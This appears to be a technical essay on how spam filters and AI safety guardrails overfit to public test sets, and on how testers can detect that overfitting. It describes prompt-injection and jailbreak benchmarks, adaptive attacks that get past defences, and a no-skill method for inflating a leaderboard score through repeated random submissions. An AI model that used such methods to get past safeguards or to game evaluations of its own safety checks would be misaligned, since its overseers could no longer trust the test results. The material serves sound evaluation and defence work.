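The algorithm chose the scores that worked best on those 7,011 messages, so their accuracy on the same messages will tend to overstate their accuracy on new mail. There were only about seven messages for every rule. If a harmless phrase happened to appear in three spam messages and no legitimate ones, the algorithm would reward a high score for that phrase, even though later legitimate messages might contain it.

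Sergeant used a better method to test version 2.50, which combined the rules with a component that learns from mail. He split customers' live mail in half, trained on one half and tested on the other. The filter was 99% accurate, with 0.1% false positives. But both halves came from the same customers, and if he split the mail at random, they also came from the same weeks.

Lynam explains why the order of messages matters. Suppose five nearly identical spam messages arrive in a short burst. A random split will probably put some of them in the training half, so the filter will already have seen close copies of the ones it is tested on. In real use, the first of the five arrives before the filter has seen any of them, and testing in order of arrival reproduces this.

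Accuracy can also fall when a filter moves from one person's mail to many people's. Sergeant says that statistical filters exceeded 99% accuracy only on personal mail, and were about 80% to 95% accurate in live testing. Some of his company's customers wanted the stock reports and sales offers that others considered spam.

A comparison by Holden, which Lynam retells, might seem to show that SpamAssassin was badly overfitted to its own project's public corpus. Holden tested filters on that corpus and on a month of one person's mail:

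| Filter | Spam missed, public corpus | Spam missed, personal mail | Legitimate mail flagged, public corpus | Legitimate mail flagged, personal mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 3.9% | 50.6% | 0.14% | 0% |
| DSPAM | 4.0% | 48.4% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Bogofilter | 9.7% | 4.8% | 0.12% | 0% |
| CRM114 | 3.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 18.5% |

SpamAssassin's drop is very large, but DSPAM, a separate filter that relies on learning instead of SpamAssassin's rules, had almost the same drop. The other two filters missed less spam in the personal mail than in the public corpus. The personal collection contained 3,557 spam messages and only 146 legitimate ones, so the learning filters had very little legitimate mail to learn from. Overfitting may have contributed to SpamAssassin's result, but this comparison can't show how much.

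### Six releases and twelve years of spam

SpamAssassin's fixed rules also became less effective over time. In *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, Cormack and Lynam took all the mail that one person received from August 2003 to March 2004 and replayed it to each filter in order. Lynam estimates that SpamAssassin's rules, without the learning component, missed 7.73% of spam at the start of the period and 11.37% at the end. The filters that learned from corrections showed no such decline.

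The mailbox was private, so the developers can't have fitted the rules to these particular messages, though they had probably seen similar spam elsewhere. Lynam concludes that spam had become harder to detect. Two bursts of unusual mail, one caused by a virus, make the trend less smooth than it looks from the two percentages alone.

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Guerra, Guedes and colleagues examined the change over a much longer period. They ran each of six SpamAssassin releases, dating from 2002 to 2009, on about 2.2 million messages that spam traps (addresses that exist only to attract spam) had collected since 1998. They switched off blacklists and other outside sources of information because they could not recreate the sources' earlier contents.

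For each message, Guerra and colleagues called the release with the most matching rules the "best". Release 3.2.0, from January 2007, was the best for over 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007. These percentages are not catch rates, because the release that matches the most rules can still score a message too low to block it, while a release that matches fewer may block it. They report similar results when they compared total scores. The archive contained no legitimate mail, so the study doesn't measure false positives.

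The drop looks more like adaptation by spammers than overfitting by developers, because release 3.2.0 did well on 2006 spam from a separate archive. Unless the developers had also used that archive, their rules must have matched techniques in general use.

Many such techniques then became less common. Subject lines in capitals, for example, fell from 13% of spam to 1% after the 2002 release included a rule for them. Other techniques spread despite the filter. Illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% of spam to 5% after SpamAssassin began checking for them.

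The timing doesn't prove that spammers were reacting to SpamAssassin. Developers write rules for whatever is common at the time, and a common technique may decline anyway. Guerra and colleagues attribute the decline of one way of disguising text with HTML to rules that appeared in release 3.0.0, but that release came out in June 2004, after the decline had started at the end of 2003. The developers also built each release on earlier spam, so overfitting would also produce a closer match to earlier mail. To distinguish overfitting from a reaction by spammers, someone would have to compare 2006 spam that the developers had used with 2006 spam they had never seen.

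Newer releases sometimes missed messages that older ones had caught. Guerra and colleagues also grouped messages by which releases would have blocked them at the usual threshold. In one group, about 11% of the archive, release 3.2.0 blocked a third of the messages and the newer 3.3.0 blocked practically none. This may be partly because the developers removed 253 rules between the two releases. Guerra and colleagues suggest combining old and new filters, since some spammers keep using old techniques.

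Spam filters are only partly comparable to agent safeguards. A spammer may study a filter and reword messages to get past it, but a coding agent that deletes a production database by mistake isn't trying to evade the safeguard. The agent's mistakes can still change when the builder switches to a new model, so the safeguard can become less effective even without an adversary. An attacker who plants instructions for the agent to read is much more like a spammer, and can try different wordings until one gets through.

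### The TREC Spam Track

From 2005 to 2007, Cormack and Lynam's Spam Track compared filters on public and private mail. It was part of TREC, an annual research conference hosted by NIST.

The test program gave each filter one message at a time, in order of arrival. The filter returned a verdict and a score for how likely the message was to be spam, and the program then told it the correct answer. This represents an ideal user who reports every mistake immediately. *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2006) also describes a second version in which the corrections came 500 to 1,000 messages later on average, because real users read their mail in batches. Most filters did worse with the delay.

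Groups ran their filters on the public corpora themselves. For the private corpora, they handed over their filters, and the organisers or the mail's owners ran them. The three private corpora in 2005 came from people identified as Mr X, S. B. and T. M., and the organisers never had access to the mail of the last two. Developers could therefore get a score on realistic mail without anyone publishing that mail.

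The track's main measure takes a random spam message and a random legitimate one and finds how often the filter gives the legitimate message the higher spam score. Lower is better. Lynam found that public and private corpora gave similar results, and he concluded that public corpora were valid research tools. He was referring mainly to rankings, which he says changed little between corpora apart from a few large exceptions. The 2005 ranks of four of the 46 filters in his comparison include some of those exceptions:

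| Filter | Public corpus | Mr X | S. B. | T. M. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jožef Stefan Institute, second entry | 1 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| CRM114, second entry | 14 | 3 | 16 | 4 |
| Bogofilter | 9 | 1 | 13 | 21 |
| IBM Research, first entry | 8 | 35 | 20 | 3 |

IBM's entry came 8th on the public corpus, 35th on Mr X's mail and 3rd on T. M.'s. Its two private ranks were further apart than either was from its public rank, so its poor rank on Mr X's mail is weak evidence that IBM had fitted it to public mail.

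The error rates agreed much less than the rankings. The institute's filter put the wrong message first in about 2 of every 10,000 pairs on the public corpus, 7 on Mr X's mail, 14 on T. M.'s and 29 on S. B.'s. A researcher could have learned a lot from the public corpus about which filter was best, but a buyer who used it to estimate how many mistakes to expect could have been wrong by a factor of 15. Someone choosing an agent safeguard usually needs to know both which one is best and how many mistakes it will make.

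Results on public and private mail may have agreed because nobody had been able to tune a filter to the public mail. This explanation works for 2006, when, according to Cormack, groups received the public corpora only after submitting their filters. The public mail was therefore as new to the developers as the private mail, so overfitting could not have produced a gap between results on the two. Cormack says that results were generally consistent, although the Chinese public corpus was much easier than the others and S. B.'s new mail was harder.

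However, Lynam's ranking comparison comes from 2005, and it is unclear whether the public mail came out before or after that year's filters. The test design may also have helped, because the filters learned from each corpus as they worked through it. Their results therefore probably depended less on anything the developers had fitted beforehand, an advantage that a fixed set of rules would not have had.

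The agreement therefore doesn't show that a public corpus remains a fair test once developers have had it for a year. In 2006 the organisers gave participants the 2005 public corpus for development and scored the filters on four new corpora.

Lynam also described how his own choices could have inflated a result. He tried various ways of combining the 2005 filters' verdicts on Mr X's mail, then tested only the promising ones on the other three corpora. He calls the Mr X results "somewhat 'cherry picked'". The combination that did best on Mr X's mail cut the best single filter's error by 78% on that mail, 73% on T. M.'s and 63% on the public corpus. On S. B.'s mail the cut was 28%, which could have been chance because that corpus held only 775 spam messages. As expected, the gain was largest on the mail he had used to choose the method, but most of it carried over to the two larger corpora.

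### Clues that give away a mixed corpus

Few people will publish their own mail, so the organisers built public corpora from different sources. For 2005 they used about 43,000 messages that a federal investigation of the energy company Enron had made public. The messages dated from 2001 and 2002 and included little spam. The organisers added about 50,000 spam messages from 2005 and altered them to look as if they had reached Enron's mail server during the earlier period.

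A filter could have separated much of this mail by age without learning anything about spam. To prevent this, the organisers ran two filters on the corpus and examined which features they relied on. They then removed a few giveaways, including incorrect uses of daylight saving time and versions of server software that didn't fit the date.

In *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) trained a filter on old legitimate mail and new spam, then tested it on new mail of both kinds. It missed almost no spam, but its false positive rate rose dramatically, even when the legitimate training mail was only a month or two older than the spam. The filter had learned to use clues to a message's age, so it mistook new legitimate mail for spam. Training on old mail of both kinds worked better, although the training mail was older on average.

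Removing the explicit dates from the message headers made no measurable difference. Other clues remained:

- the time-zone offset, which changes with daylight saving time;
- the names and software versions of mail servers;
- message identifiers generated from the time of sending;
- dates quoted in replies, and phrases such as "thanks for making 2006 a great year".

Removing the headers eliminated the problem but made the filter's error about ten times larger, because headers also contain real evidence of spam. Martins da Cruz and Cormack trained the same filter to tell new messages from old ones and looked at which clues it used. When they removed only those clues, the filter recovered.

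Without the clues, old training mail did less harm than people usually assumed. On a second person's mail, the filter's error rose only from about 0.015% to 0.025% as the training mail aged by up to ten months. Both figures are uncertain, and the real change could have been larger or zero. The filter was trained on one person's mail, so the result doesn't contradict the decline of SpamAssassin's fixed rules. But it suggests that spam changes more slowly in some respects than the 3.2.0 figures imply.

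A tester can use the same technique on planted database deletions. If the tester wrote all the deletions in one week and took the harmless controls from last year's real sessions, the two sets may differ in dates, software versions and request style. The tester can remove the final command from every session and train a simple classifier to predict which sessions contained a planted deletion. Some success is reasonable, since a dangerous command may follow naturally from what came before. But if the classifier relies on a version number, the tester should remove that clue before scoring any safeguard.

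### Live mail

TREC didn't let filters use the network, because blacklists change from day to day and nobody could have repeated the test exactly. The ban left out a defence that many filters use in practice, much as offline antivirus tests leave out cloud-based detection.

In 2008 another conference, CEAS, ran a 72-hour live competition in which filters received mail as it arrived and could use any outside resource. The organisers later repeated the test in a laboratory with the same messages, and also ran filters on private mail from a service provider. According to Lynam, one entry that combined two learning methods ranked the wrong message first in about 4 of every 10,000 pairs in the live competition. On the private mail, its error rate was about 567 in 10,000, which was still the best result.

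Overfitting to public mail probably doesn't explain most of this difference. The private test treated real users' reports as correct, including the mistaken ones, and the filters received only some of those reports, often late. A filter could learn from a wrong report and then be marked wrong for disagreeing with another. The live competition used mail from traps, where the correct answer is much easier to determine. The private mail was more realistic but may have made the filters look worse than they were.

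By contrast, Lynam warns that leaving out messages of uncertain status tends to inflate scores, presumably because filters also struggle with many of the messages that human judges find difficult. In a two-week test of 41 commercial filters, the magazine Network World left out about 600 of 11,000 messages, some because of technical problems and others because the judges couldn't decide whether they were spam.

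Virus Bulletin made live mail part of regular product testing with VBSpam, its spam filter test. Because the mail is live, a vendor can't fit its filter to the exact messages in advance. As with live malware tests, the vendor may still have seen the same spam campaign elsewhere.

Filters can also overfit to a live feed if all the spam comes from one supplier. A vendor might buy the same feed, or its filter might rely on some quirk in how the supplier's traps collect mail. VBSpam has had a second supplier since 2010, so its testers can check for this. Suppose one filter catches 99% of the spam from the first supplier and 95% from the second. If the other filters show a similar drop, the second supplier's spam is probably harder to catch. If the other filters catch 99% from both, the first filter may be benefiting from something specific to the first feed.

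## Evidence that AI guardrails overfit to public attack sets

A guardrail checks the text going into or out of a language model, usually with a second model trained to recognise harmful requests. Researchers publish large collections of harmful prompts for testing guardrails, and developers can train their guardrails on the same prompts. Several studies have found that guardrails do much worse on prompts from outside these collections, though overfitting doesn't explain all of the drops in performance.

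### Ten guardrails and 145 new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Of the public prompts, 500 were harmless and 800 were harmful. Many of the harmful ones were jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety rules) that people had used in 2022 and 2023.

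Most of the new prompts present the request as legitimate. In 47, the user claims to be doing research, and in 28, the user gives a business reason, such as testing a company's security. Six groups of ten use other approaches, including emotional pressure and attempts to override the model's instructions. The remaining ten prompts are harmless. The annotators who labelled the new prompts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement).

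Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but dropped 57.2 points to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2-5B dropped only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young considers Qwen3Guard's drop consistent with severe overfitting and possibly contamination, but says that contamination can't be proven and that the two sets of prompts may simply differ.

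These figures are accuracies, which count harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. Harmless prompts make up 38% of the public set and 7% of the new one, so a guardrail that allows nearly everything will score much better on the public set even if its catch rate is the same on both. Young's overall results make it possible to work out the change in catch rate to within a few points, depending on how many of the ten harmless new prompts each guardrail got right:

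| Guardrail | Fall in accuracy | Change in catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 points | Fall of 53 to 62 points |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 points | Fall of 39 to 48 points |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 37.9 points | Fall of 31 to 40 points |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 points | Between a fall of 3 and a rise of 6 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 6.5 points | Between a fall of 5 and a rise of 4 |

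Qwen3Guard's drop is just as large when only harmful prompts are counted, but LlamaGuard's disappears because it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set.

Granite Guardian 3.2-5B's result was steady, but the model caught only about half of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless ones. In 11.1% of cases it answered the prompt instead of classifying it, sometimes producing the harmful text it was supposed to block. Young suggests that it may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where new attacks are likely. It caught more of the new prompts than Qwen3Guard, but across the whole test it wrongly flagged harmless prompts almost four times as often.

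### Were the new prompts harder?

The public prompts often ask openly for something harmful, such as malware, but some of the new ones barely seem harmful. One asks, "What household chemicals should never be mixed together?" Young classes this prompt as borderline. The guardrails allowed 88% of the borderline group, and nearly all of those allowed prompts counted as misses. Many people would say that a guardrail should allow a question about household safety. The measured catch rate on new prompts may therefore be too low, even though the annotators agreed with each other.

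Young also acknowledges a possible bias towards styles of attack that were expected to work. The small sample gives a margin of error of about 8 points, far too little to explain a fall of more than 50.

Error rates varied widely with the difficulty of the prompts, even within the public set. Across all the guardrails, they were between 9% and 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, a benchmark of mostly plain requests, but 55% and 57% on the two collections of jailbreaks. Builders could have trained on any of these prompts, so a gap of 30 points or more can arise between two kinds of prompt that are equally public.

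Young also tried seven templates for the instructions around each prompt. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1.0 point, which Young takes as a sign that the model understands harm in general. But the prompts stayed the same, so a guardrail that had memorised them could have been just as consistent.

### A perfect score, then zero

In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report an even larger fall. They tested a detector from the company Protect AI on 50 prompts written by a language model, some of which probably resembled known public attacks. The detector got a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on these prompts, but 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, the 200 requests in JailbreakBench. F1 combines the catch rate with the share of flagged items that are harmful, and it is zero if a detector catches nothing. Neves and colleagues call the result evidence of memorisation.

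The second set, JBB-Behaviors, doesn't contain the attacks the detector was built to find. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) lists Protect AI's model among the detectors of prompt injection, an attack that slips instructions into the text a model reads. The 50 prompts included such attacks, but JBB-Behaviors consists of ordinary requests, half harmful and half harmless. Young quotes a harmful one about how to hack into a corporate network. It contains no injected instruction, so there is little reason for an injection detector to flag it, and missing such requests doesn't show that the detector is overfitted.

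The F1 of zero also depends on the detector's cut-off. Neves and colleagues say they tried many cut-offs and reported the best F1 for each model. But half of the requests are harmful, so a cut-off low enough to flag every request would give an F1 of 0.667. The reported zero therefore looks like the result at one fixed cut-off. By another measure in the same table, the detector scored a harmful request higher than a harmless one about 60% of the time, slightly better than guessing.

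GuardNet, the detector that Neves and colleagues built, also did worse on JBB-Behaviors. Its F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.71, and it flagged 53% of the harmless requests. Part of the fall is because they got the 0.92 by trying different cut-offs on the 50 test prompts and taking the best result. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, GuardNet scored 0.77 on those prompts. They warn against choosing a cut-off on the final test set for this reason.

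An early version of GuardNet provides better evidence of overfitting. It did well on data like its training data but had an F1 of only 0.46 on a separate holdout. After Neves and colleagues trained the same kind of network on more varied attacks, it scored 0.87 on the same holdout, so the holdout's difficulty can't explain the first version's low score. But the added training data may have included prompts close to those in the holdout, which would exaggerate the improvement.

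Neves and colleagues also cite a smaller estimate by Fomin. Researchers usually train and test detectors on separate parts of the same datasets. Fomin found that detectors tested this way scored up to 8.4 points higher than when tested on a dataset left out of training altogether.

### Subtracting the fall of an untuned model

A tester can estimate how much harder the new prompts are by giving both sets to a reference model that nobody has tuned as a safeguard. The best choice is usually the general-purpose model the safeguard was built from. If the new set is harder, the reference model's catch rate should drop too. The tester subtracts that drop from the drop in the safeguard's catch rate.

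Suppose a tuned safeguard catches 95% of the known planted actions and 60% of the new ones, while the reference model catches 70% and 62%:

| | Known seeds | New seeds | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned safeguard | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| Reference model | 70% | 62% | 8 points |

With *K* and *N* again standing for the catch rates on known and new seeds, the calculation is:

$$(K_{\text{safeguard}}-N_{\text{safeguard}})-(K_{\text{reference}}-N_{\text{reference}})=35-8=27$$

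Harder seeds can explain 8 of the 35 points, and the other 27 are evidence of overfitting. In this example, the tuning also left the safeguard slightly worse than the reference model on new seeds.

The subtraction assumes that harder seeds would lower both models' catch rates by the same number of points, which may be wrong when one starts at 95% and the other at 70%. The tester can check how much this matters by comparing the models in other ways. The reference model kept 62/70 of its catch rate, or about 89%. If the safeguard had done the same, it would have fallen to 84%, leaving 24 points of its drop to be explained by overfitting. The reference model's ratio of catches to misses fell by 30%, and the same change would have taken the safeguard only from 95% to 93%, leaving 33 points. All three estimates are large, so the conclusion is fairly safe here, but the exact figure of 27 points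 is unreliable.

The reference model also must not have seen either set before. A general-purpose model may have read the public prompts in its training data, which would raise its score on them and make the test understate overfitting. For example, if contamination accounts for 4 of the reference model's 70 points, the harder seeds lower its score by only 4 points, and overfitting accounts for 31.

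Three other precautions matter:

- Both models need similar false positive rates on the same harmless controls.
- The tester must not choose new seeds because the tuned safeguard missed them, as that would exaggerate its fall.
- The new seeds should be of the same kinds as the old ones, or the subtraction will count a gap in the safeguard's training as overfitting.

The estimate also needs many seeds. With 200 in each set, the margin of error on the 27 points is about 12 points either way, if the results are independent.

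Young tested only guardrails, so the published results don't allow this subtraction for Qwen3Guard. LlamaGuard's steady catch rate is not a good substitute, because LlamaGuard is also a tuned guardrail and missed most of the public prompts. The study shows that Qwen3Guard's public score was a very poor guide to its performance on the new prompts, but not how much of the fall was due to overfitting.

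### Flaws in the benchmarks for agents

Results on text prompts don't necessarily apply to agents, so safeguards for agents need separate tests. *RAIL Guard* (2026) tests each of four models on 400 scenarios and reports that for three of them, the safety of their text was a poor predictor of the safety of their tool calls.

Most of these tests use prompt injections hidden in something the agent reads, such as an email. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent ordinary tasks in simulated bank, travel, Slack and office accounts, with injections planted in the data. It records how often the attacks succeed and how often the agent still completes the user's task.

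Bhagwatkar and colleagues found mistakes in AgentDojo and two similar benchmarks. Some of AgentDojo's injections overwrote information that the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent could not have completed the task even if it had ignored the attack. Some scoring rules also counted a task as failed when the agent had completed it but sent an extra message. After they fixed these problems, an undefended GPT-4o agent completed 72% of its tasks under attack, up from 61%.

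Agent Security Bench had a more serious fault. It added the attacker's tools to the ones the agent had selected, then counted any use of the attacker's tools as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 9%. The third benchmark, InjecAgent, doesn't measure whether the agent can still complete its tasks, so a defence that blocks everything would get a perfect score.

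The faults in AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench made agents look worse than they were, whereas overfitting makes them look better. The faults still matter when comparing scores on an old benchmark and a new one. On Agent Security Bench, a change in the test moved the result by 64 points without any change in the agent.

The attacks were also easy to stop. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a simple defence in which a general-purpose model rewrites tool outputs to leave out suspicious instructions. Attack success fell to zero on AgentDojo and on τ-bench, a fourth benchmark to which they had added attacks. It was 0.3% or less on InjecAgent. They claim perfect security on all four benchmarks, but their table shows 16% attack success on Agent Security Bench, which they attribute to harmless-looking tool calls that the benchmark counts as attacks.

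Overfitting probably didn't produce the zero attack success rates, because the defence used the same instructions on every benchmark. Attack success also stayed close to zero with models whose training data ended before AgentDojo came out, so contamination is unlikely if the stated dates are right. However, stronger attacks, some adapted to the defence, succeeded 30% of the time on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. A score on a fixed set of attacks can therefore overstate protection even if nobody has fitted the defence to that set. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences across five models and also found that fixed injection strings often overstate protection.

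The test settings may also be unrepresentative. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) notes that earlier agent-safety benchmarks run in simulated Python environments, and it instead tests agents on platforms that developers use for real products. A safeguard developed using only simulated databases may have learned features of the simulation, much as a spam filter can learn the date of a message.

### A safeguard trained on one benchmark and tested on another

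In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a safeguard called TS-Guard to check each tool call before it runs. TS-Guard reads the user's request, the record of the agent's actions so far and the proposed call. They trained it on data from the AgentAlign dataset and three of the ten subject areas in Agent Security Bench, then tested it on the other seven areas and on two benchmarks not used in training, AgentDojo and AgentHarm.

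They also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the general-purpose model they built TS-Guard from, so the reference-model test can be applied to real data. The catch rates below are the ones they reported, and the false positive rates are calculated from their accuracies and sample counts.

| | Agent Security Bench | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard, catch rate | 94% | 89% |
| TS-Guard, false positive rate | 4% | 7% |
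| Untuned model, catch rate | 84% | 99% |
| Untuned model, false positive rate | 78% | 78% |

TS-Guard's catch rate fell by about 4 points on AgentDojo, the less familiar benchmark, while the untuned model's rose by 15. Subtracting one change from the other attributes 19 points to overfitting. By this measure, TS-Guard would have had to catch 109% of the harmful calls on AgentDojo to show no overfitting, so the assumption that both models gain or lose the same number of points clearly fails here. The untuned model is also a poor reference because it flagged more than three quarters of the harmless calls.

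Using F1 instead gives the opposite answer. TS-Guard's score fell by 8.6 points and the untuned model's by 12.5, which would mean no overfitting. But F1 also depends on the share of harmful items in a test, which was 48% on Agent Security Bench and 29% on AgentDojo. A model with the same catch and false positive rates on both would therefore have a lower F1 on AgentDojo, so this calculation doesn't give a usable estimate either.

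TS-Guard's results on AgentDojo are more informative on their own. TS-Guard wasn't trained on AgentDojo, yet it caught 89% of the harmful calls there with 7% false positives, so it can't have learned only to recognise its training examples. It may still do worse on attacks unlike those in any of these benchmarks.

Mou and colleagues also tested Qwen3Guard, which caught 85% of the harmful calls on AgentHarm, where the user openly asks for something harmful, but only 2% on AgentDojo, where the user's request is innocent and the harm comes from an injection. As with Protect AI's detector, the result reflects what the product was built for more than it reflects overfitting. Qwen3Guard's builders trained it to moderate text, not to judge an agent's actions.

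### What a similarity check misses

TS-Guard's results on AgentDojo would mean much less if its training data had included similar examples. Mou and colleagues checked for this by using a model to turn each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then measured the similarity between each test example and its closest training example, with 1 meaning identical, and counted anything below 0.9 as free of leakage.

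When Mou and colleagues compared user requests and tool descriptions together, the highest similarity for any test example was 0.86, below the limit of 0.9. When they compared only the requests, about 1.5% of the AgentDojo examples were at or above the limit for similarity to AgentAlign. Training examples were usually much closer to each other, so they reasonably concluded that few test requests were near copies of training requests.

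But the check covered only requests and tool descriptions. It left out the agent's actions, the session history and the text of any injection, where the harm often is. For example, one user may ask an agent to free some disk space and another to tidy up a project. The requests aren't very similar, but in both sessions the agent might run the same command to delete the production database. A safeguard that had memorised the command from one session would catch the other in testing, and the similarity check would not detect the leakage.

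The check could also make the opposite error and treat two cases as near copies when a safeguard has to tell them apart. For example, two users may make the same request to remove an old table, and one agent may delete the right table while the other deletes the production database.

Examples can also resemble each other because of how they were made. In Mou and colleagues' data, about half of the attack tools from Agent Security Bench have names or descriptions that make their purpose obvious. A safeguard could learn to recognize that style in the three training areas and use it to detect attack tools in the other seven, even if no two tools have similar descriptions. This may be part of why TS-Guard did best on that benchmark.

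Checking TS-Guard's own training data can't show what the underlying Qwen model was trained on earlier. AgentDojo is public, so Qwen's training data could have included it.

A more thorough check for planted deletions would separately compare each session's request, history, any injected text and final command. Before comparing commands, the tester should replace table and server names with placeholders, so that commands differing only in those names count as copies. The tester should also read the closest pairs, because no single similarity score reliably separates copies from related examples.

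The tester can then group the test seeds by how close they are to the training data and compare catch rates. If a safeguard catches 95% of the closest third and 65% of the most distant third, it may be relying on recognition. But the distant seeds may also be harder to catch, so the tester should run the reference model on the same groups.

### Rules and allowlists for agents

Hand-written rules are the closest equivalent to antivirus signatures among agent safeguards, and they seem to generalise badly. *AgentTrust* (2026) reports that such rules classified 48% of agent actions correctly on a realistic held-out collection, while a strong general-purpose model classified about 84% to 85% correctly. The collection wasn't impossibly hard, since the general model did well on it. But the rules may have been too narrow from the start rather than overfitted to a particular test.

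*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes a safeguard that Uber uses for its customer-facing agents. When the researchers compared designs, a classifier trained on examples from particular agents did well on those agents and worse on ones it hadn't seen. They chose a general-purpose model instead and gave it an allowlist, a written description of what each agent is supposed to do. The safeguard checks the user's request and the agent's final answer but not the steps in between, so it could miss a database deletion that appears in neither.

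Pal and colleagues tested several versions of the safeguard on a benchmark they had built. With only a general description of the agent, the safeguard wrongly approved 25.0% of the messages it should have blocked. The allowlist reduced this to 9.9%. After they studied the mistakes and rewrote parts of the allowlist, the rate on the same messages fell to 4.7%. The false positive rate stayed at about 3.7%, so the improvement did not come from blocking more acceptable messages.

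The last improvement, of about 5 points, could be partly overfitting, because the same messages were used to find the mistakes and to test the repair. The new score would look the same whether the rewritten allowlist handled a whole class of requests or only the wording of those messages. Pal and colleagues report a separate held-out validation of the rewriting in an appendix, which is the right kind of check, but the headline figure of 4.7% comes from the reused messages.

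The earlier improvement, from 25.0% to 9.9%, can't have come from studying those mistakes. But Pal and colleagues based the benchmark's labels on the same allowlist they gave to the safeguard, so the test measures how well the safeguard follows its written policy. If the policy doesn't rule out a dangerous action, the benchmark may count approving that action as correct.

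## What repeated scoring gives away

A builder that never sees the seeds can still overfit to them by scoring many versions of the safeguard and keeping the one that scores highest. The possible error in that score depends on the number of seeds and versions, and it is much larger if the builder uses each score to decide what to try next.

### Versions fixed in advance

Suppose the builder has *k* versions ready before the test, and the tester scores them all on the same *n* seeds. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that one version's measured catch rate is far from its true rate. The union bound adds up those chances for all *k* versions. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, combine the two:

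$$\Pr(\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives a 95% margin of error:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}$$

With 200 seeds, the margin is 9.6 points for one version and 14.4 points for 100 versions. The larger margin covers all 100 versions at once, including the one with the best score. Testing 10,000 versions would raise it only to 18 points. A tester with 100 versions could get back to 9.6 points by using about 450 seeds.

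These are worst-case limits. If each of 100 versions had an independent 80% chance of catching each seed, the best would typically score about 87%. Versions of the same safeguard tend to miss the same seeds, so luck usually raises the best score by less than that.

### Versions chosen after seeing scores

Most builders use the score from each change to decide what to change next. Later versions then depend on the seeds through the earlier scores, which is called adaptive overfitting, and the formula no longer applies.

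Blum and Hardt show how bad it can get with an attack that requires no skill. They had in mind Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, where entrants submit answers and see a score. For a safeguard, imagine a test of 200 commands, half harmful and half harmless, scored by the share of commands handled correctly. The attack has three steps:

1. Submit 100 lists of random answers, each saying "allow" or "block" for every command.
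2. Keep the lists that got at least half the answers right.
3. For each command, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

Each kept list is slightly better than chance on these commands, and the majority vote adds up those small advantages. About 50 lists would survive, and the vote would score about 65%. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) reverses the answers in the bad lists instead of discarding them, which would raise the score to about 71%. The vote would still be right only half the time on new commands, so the score is inflated by 21 points, well beyond the 14.4-point margin for 100 versions fixed in advance.

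The builder can overfit to the test commands without seeing them. They could score many versions of the safeguard, each using a different arbitrary but repeatable rule to turn a command's text into "allow" or "block". The final version could then take a vote among the rules that scored well.

The inflation from this attack grows roughly as √(*k*/*n*), so quadrupling the number of rounds about doubles it. For versions fixed in advance, the margin grows only as √(log *k*/*n*).

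Ordinary tuning can have an effect similar to guessing. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who follows a common procedure. The analyst had 10,000 training records and a holdout set of the same size. Each record had 10,000 attributes and a label, all generated at random, so no method could predict the labels better than chance.

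The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a simple classifier, which scored over 63% on the holdout. The analyst had used the holdout only to check individual attributes, but those checks selected attributes that happened to fit it. A builder who tries 100 small changes to a safeguard's instructions and combines the ones that raised the score does much the same thing.

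### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives the builder a new score only for a clear improvement. The tester chooses a step η, for example 5 points, and does the following for each version:

1. Score the version privately.
2. If the score beats the last displayed score by more than η, display the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, display the old score again.

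With a step of 5 points, six versions might produce this:

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private score | 81% | 84% | 79% | 86.5% | 89% | 91% |
| Displayed score | 80% | 80% | 80% | 85% | 85% | 90% |

The builder can't tell whether a new version did slightly better or worse than an earlier one, and so can't accumulate small lucky gains. The displayed score can rise only about 1/η times, however many versions the builder submits.

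The guarantee concerns the best version so far. Let *C* be a version's true rate and *D* the displayed score after *t* versions. If the seeds are independent draws from the actions the safeguard will face, then for any ε above zero:

$$\Pr\left(\left|\max_{i\le t} C_i - D_t\right| > \varepsilon+\eta\right) \le \exp\left(-2\varepsilon^2 n + \left(\tfrac{1}{\eta}+2\right)\ln\tfrac{4t}{\eta} + 1\right)$$

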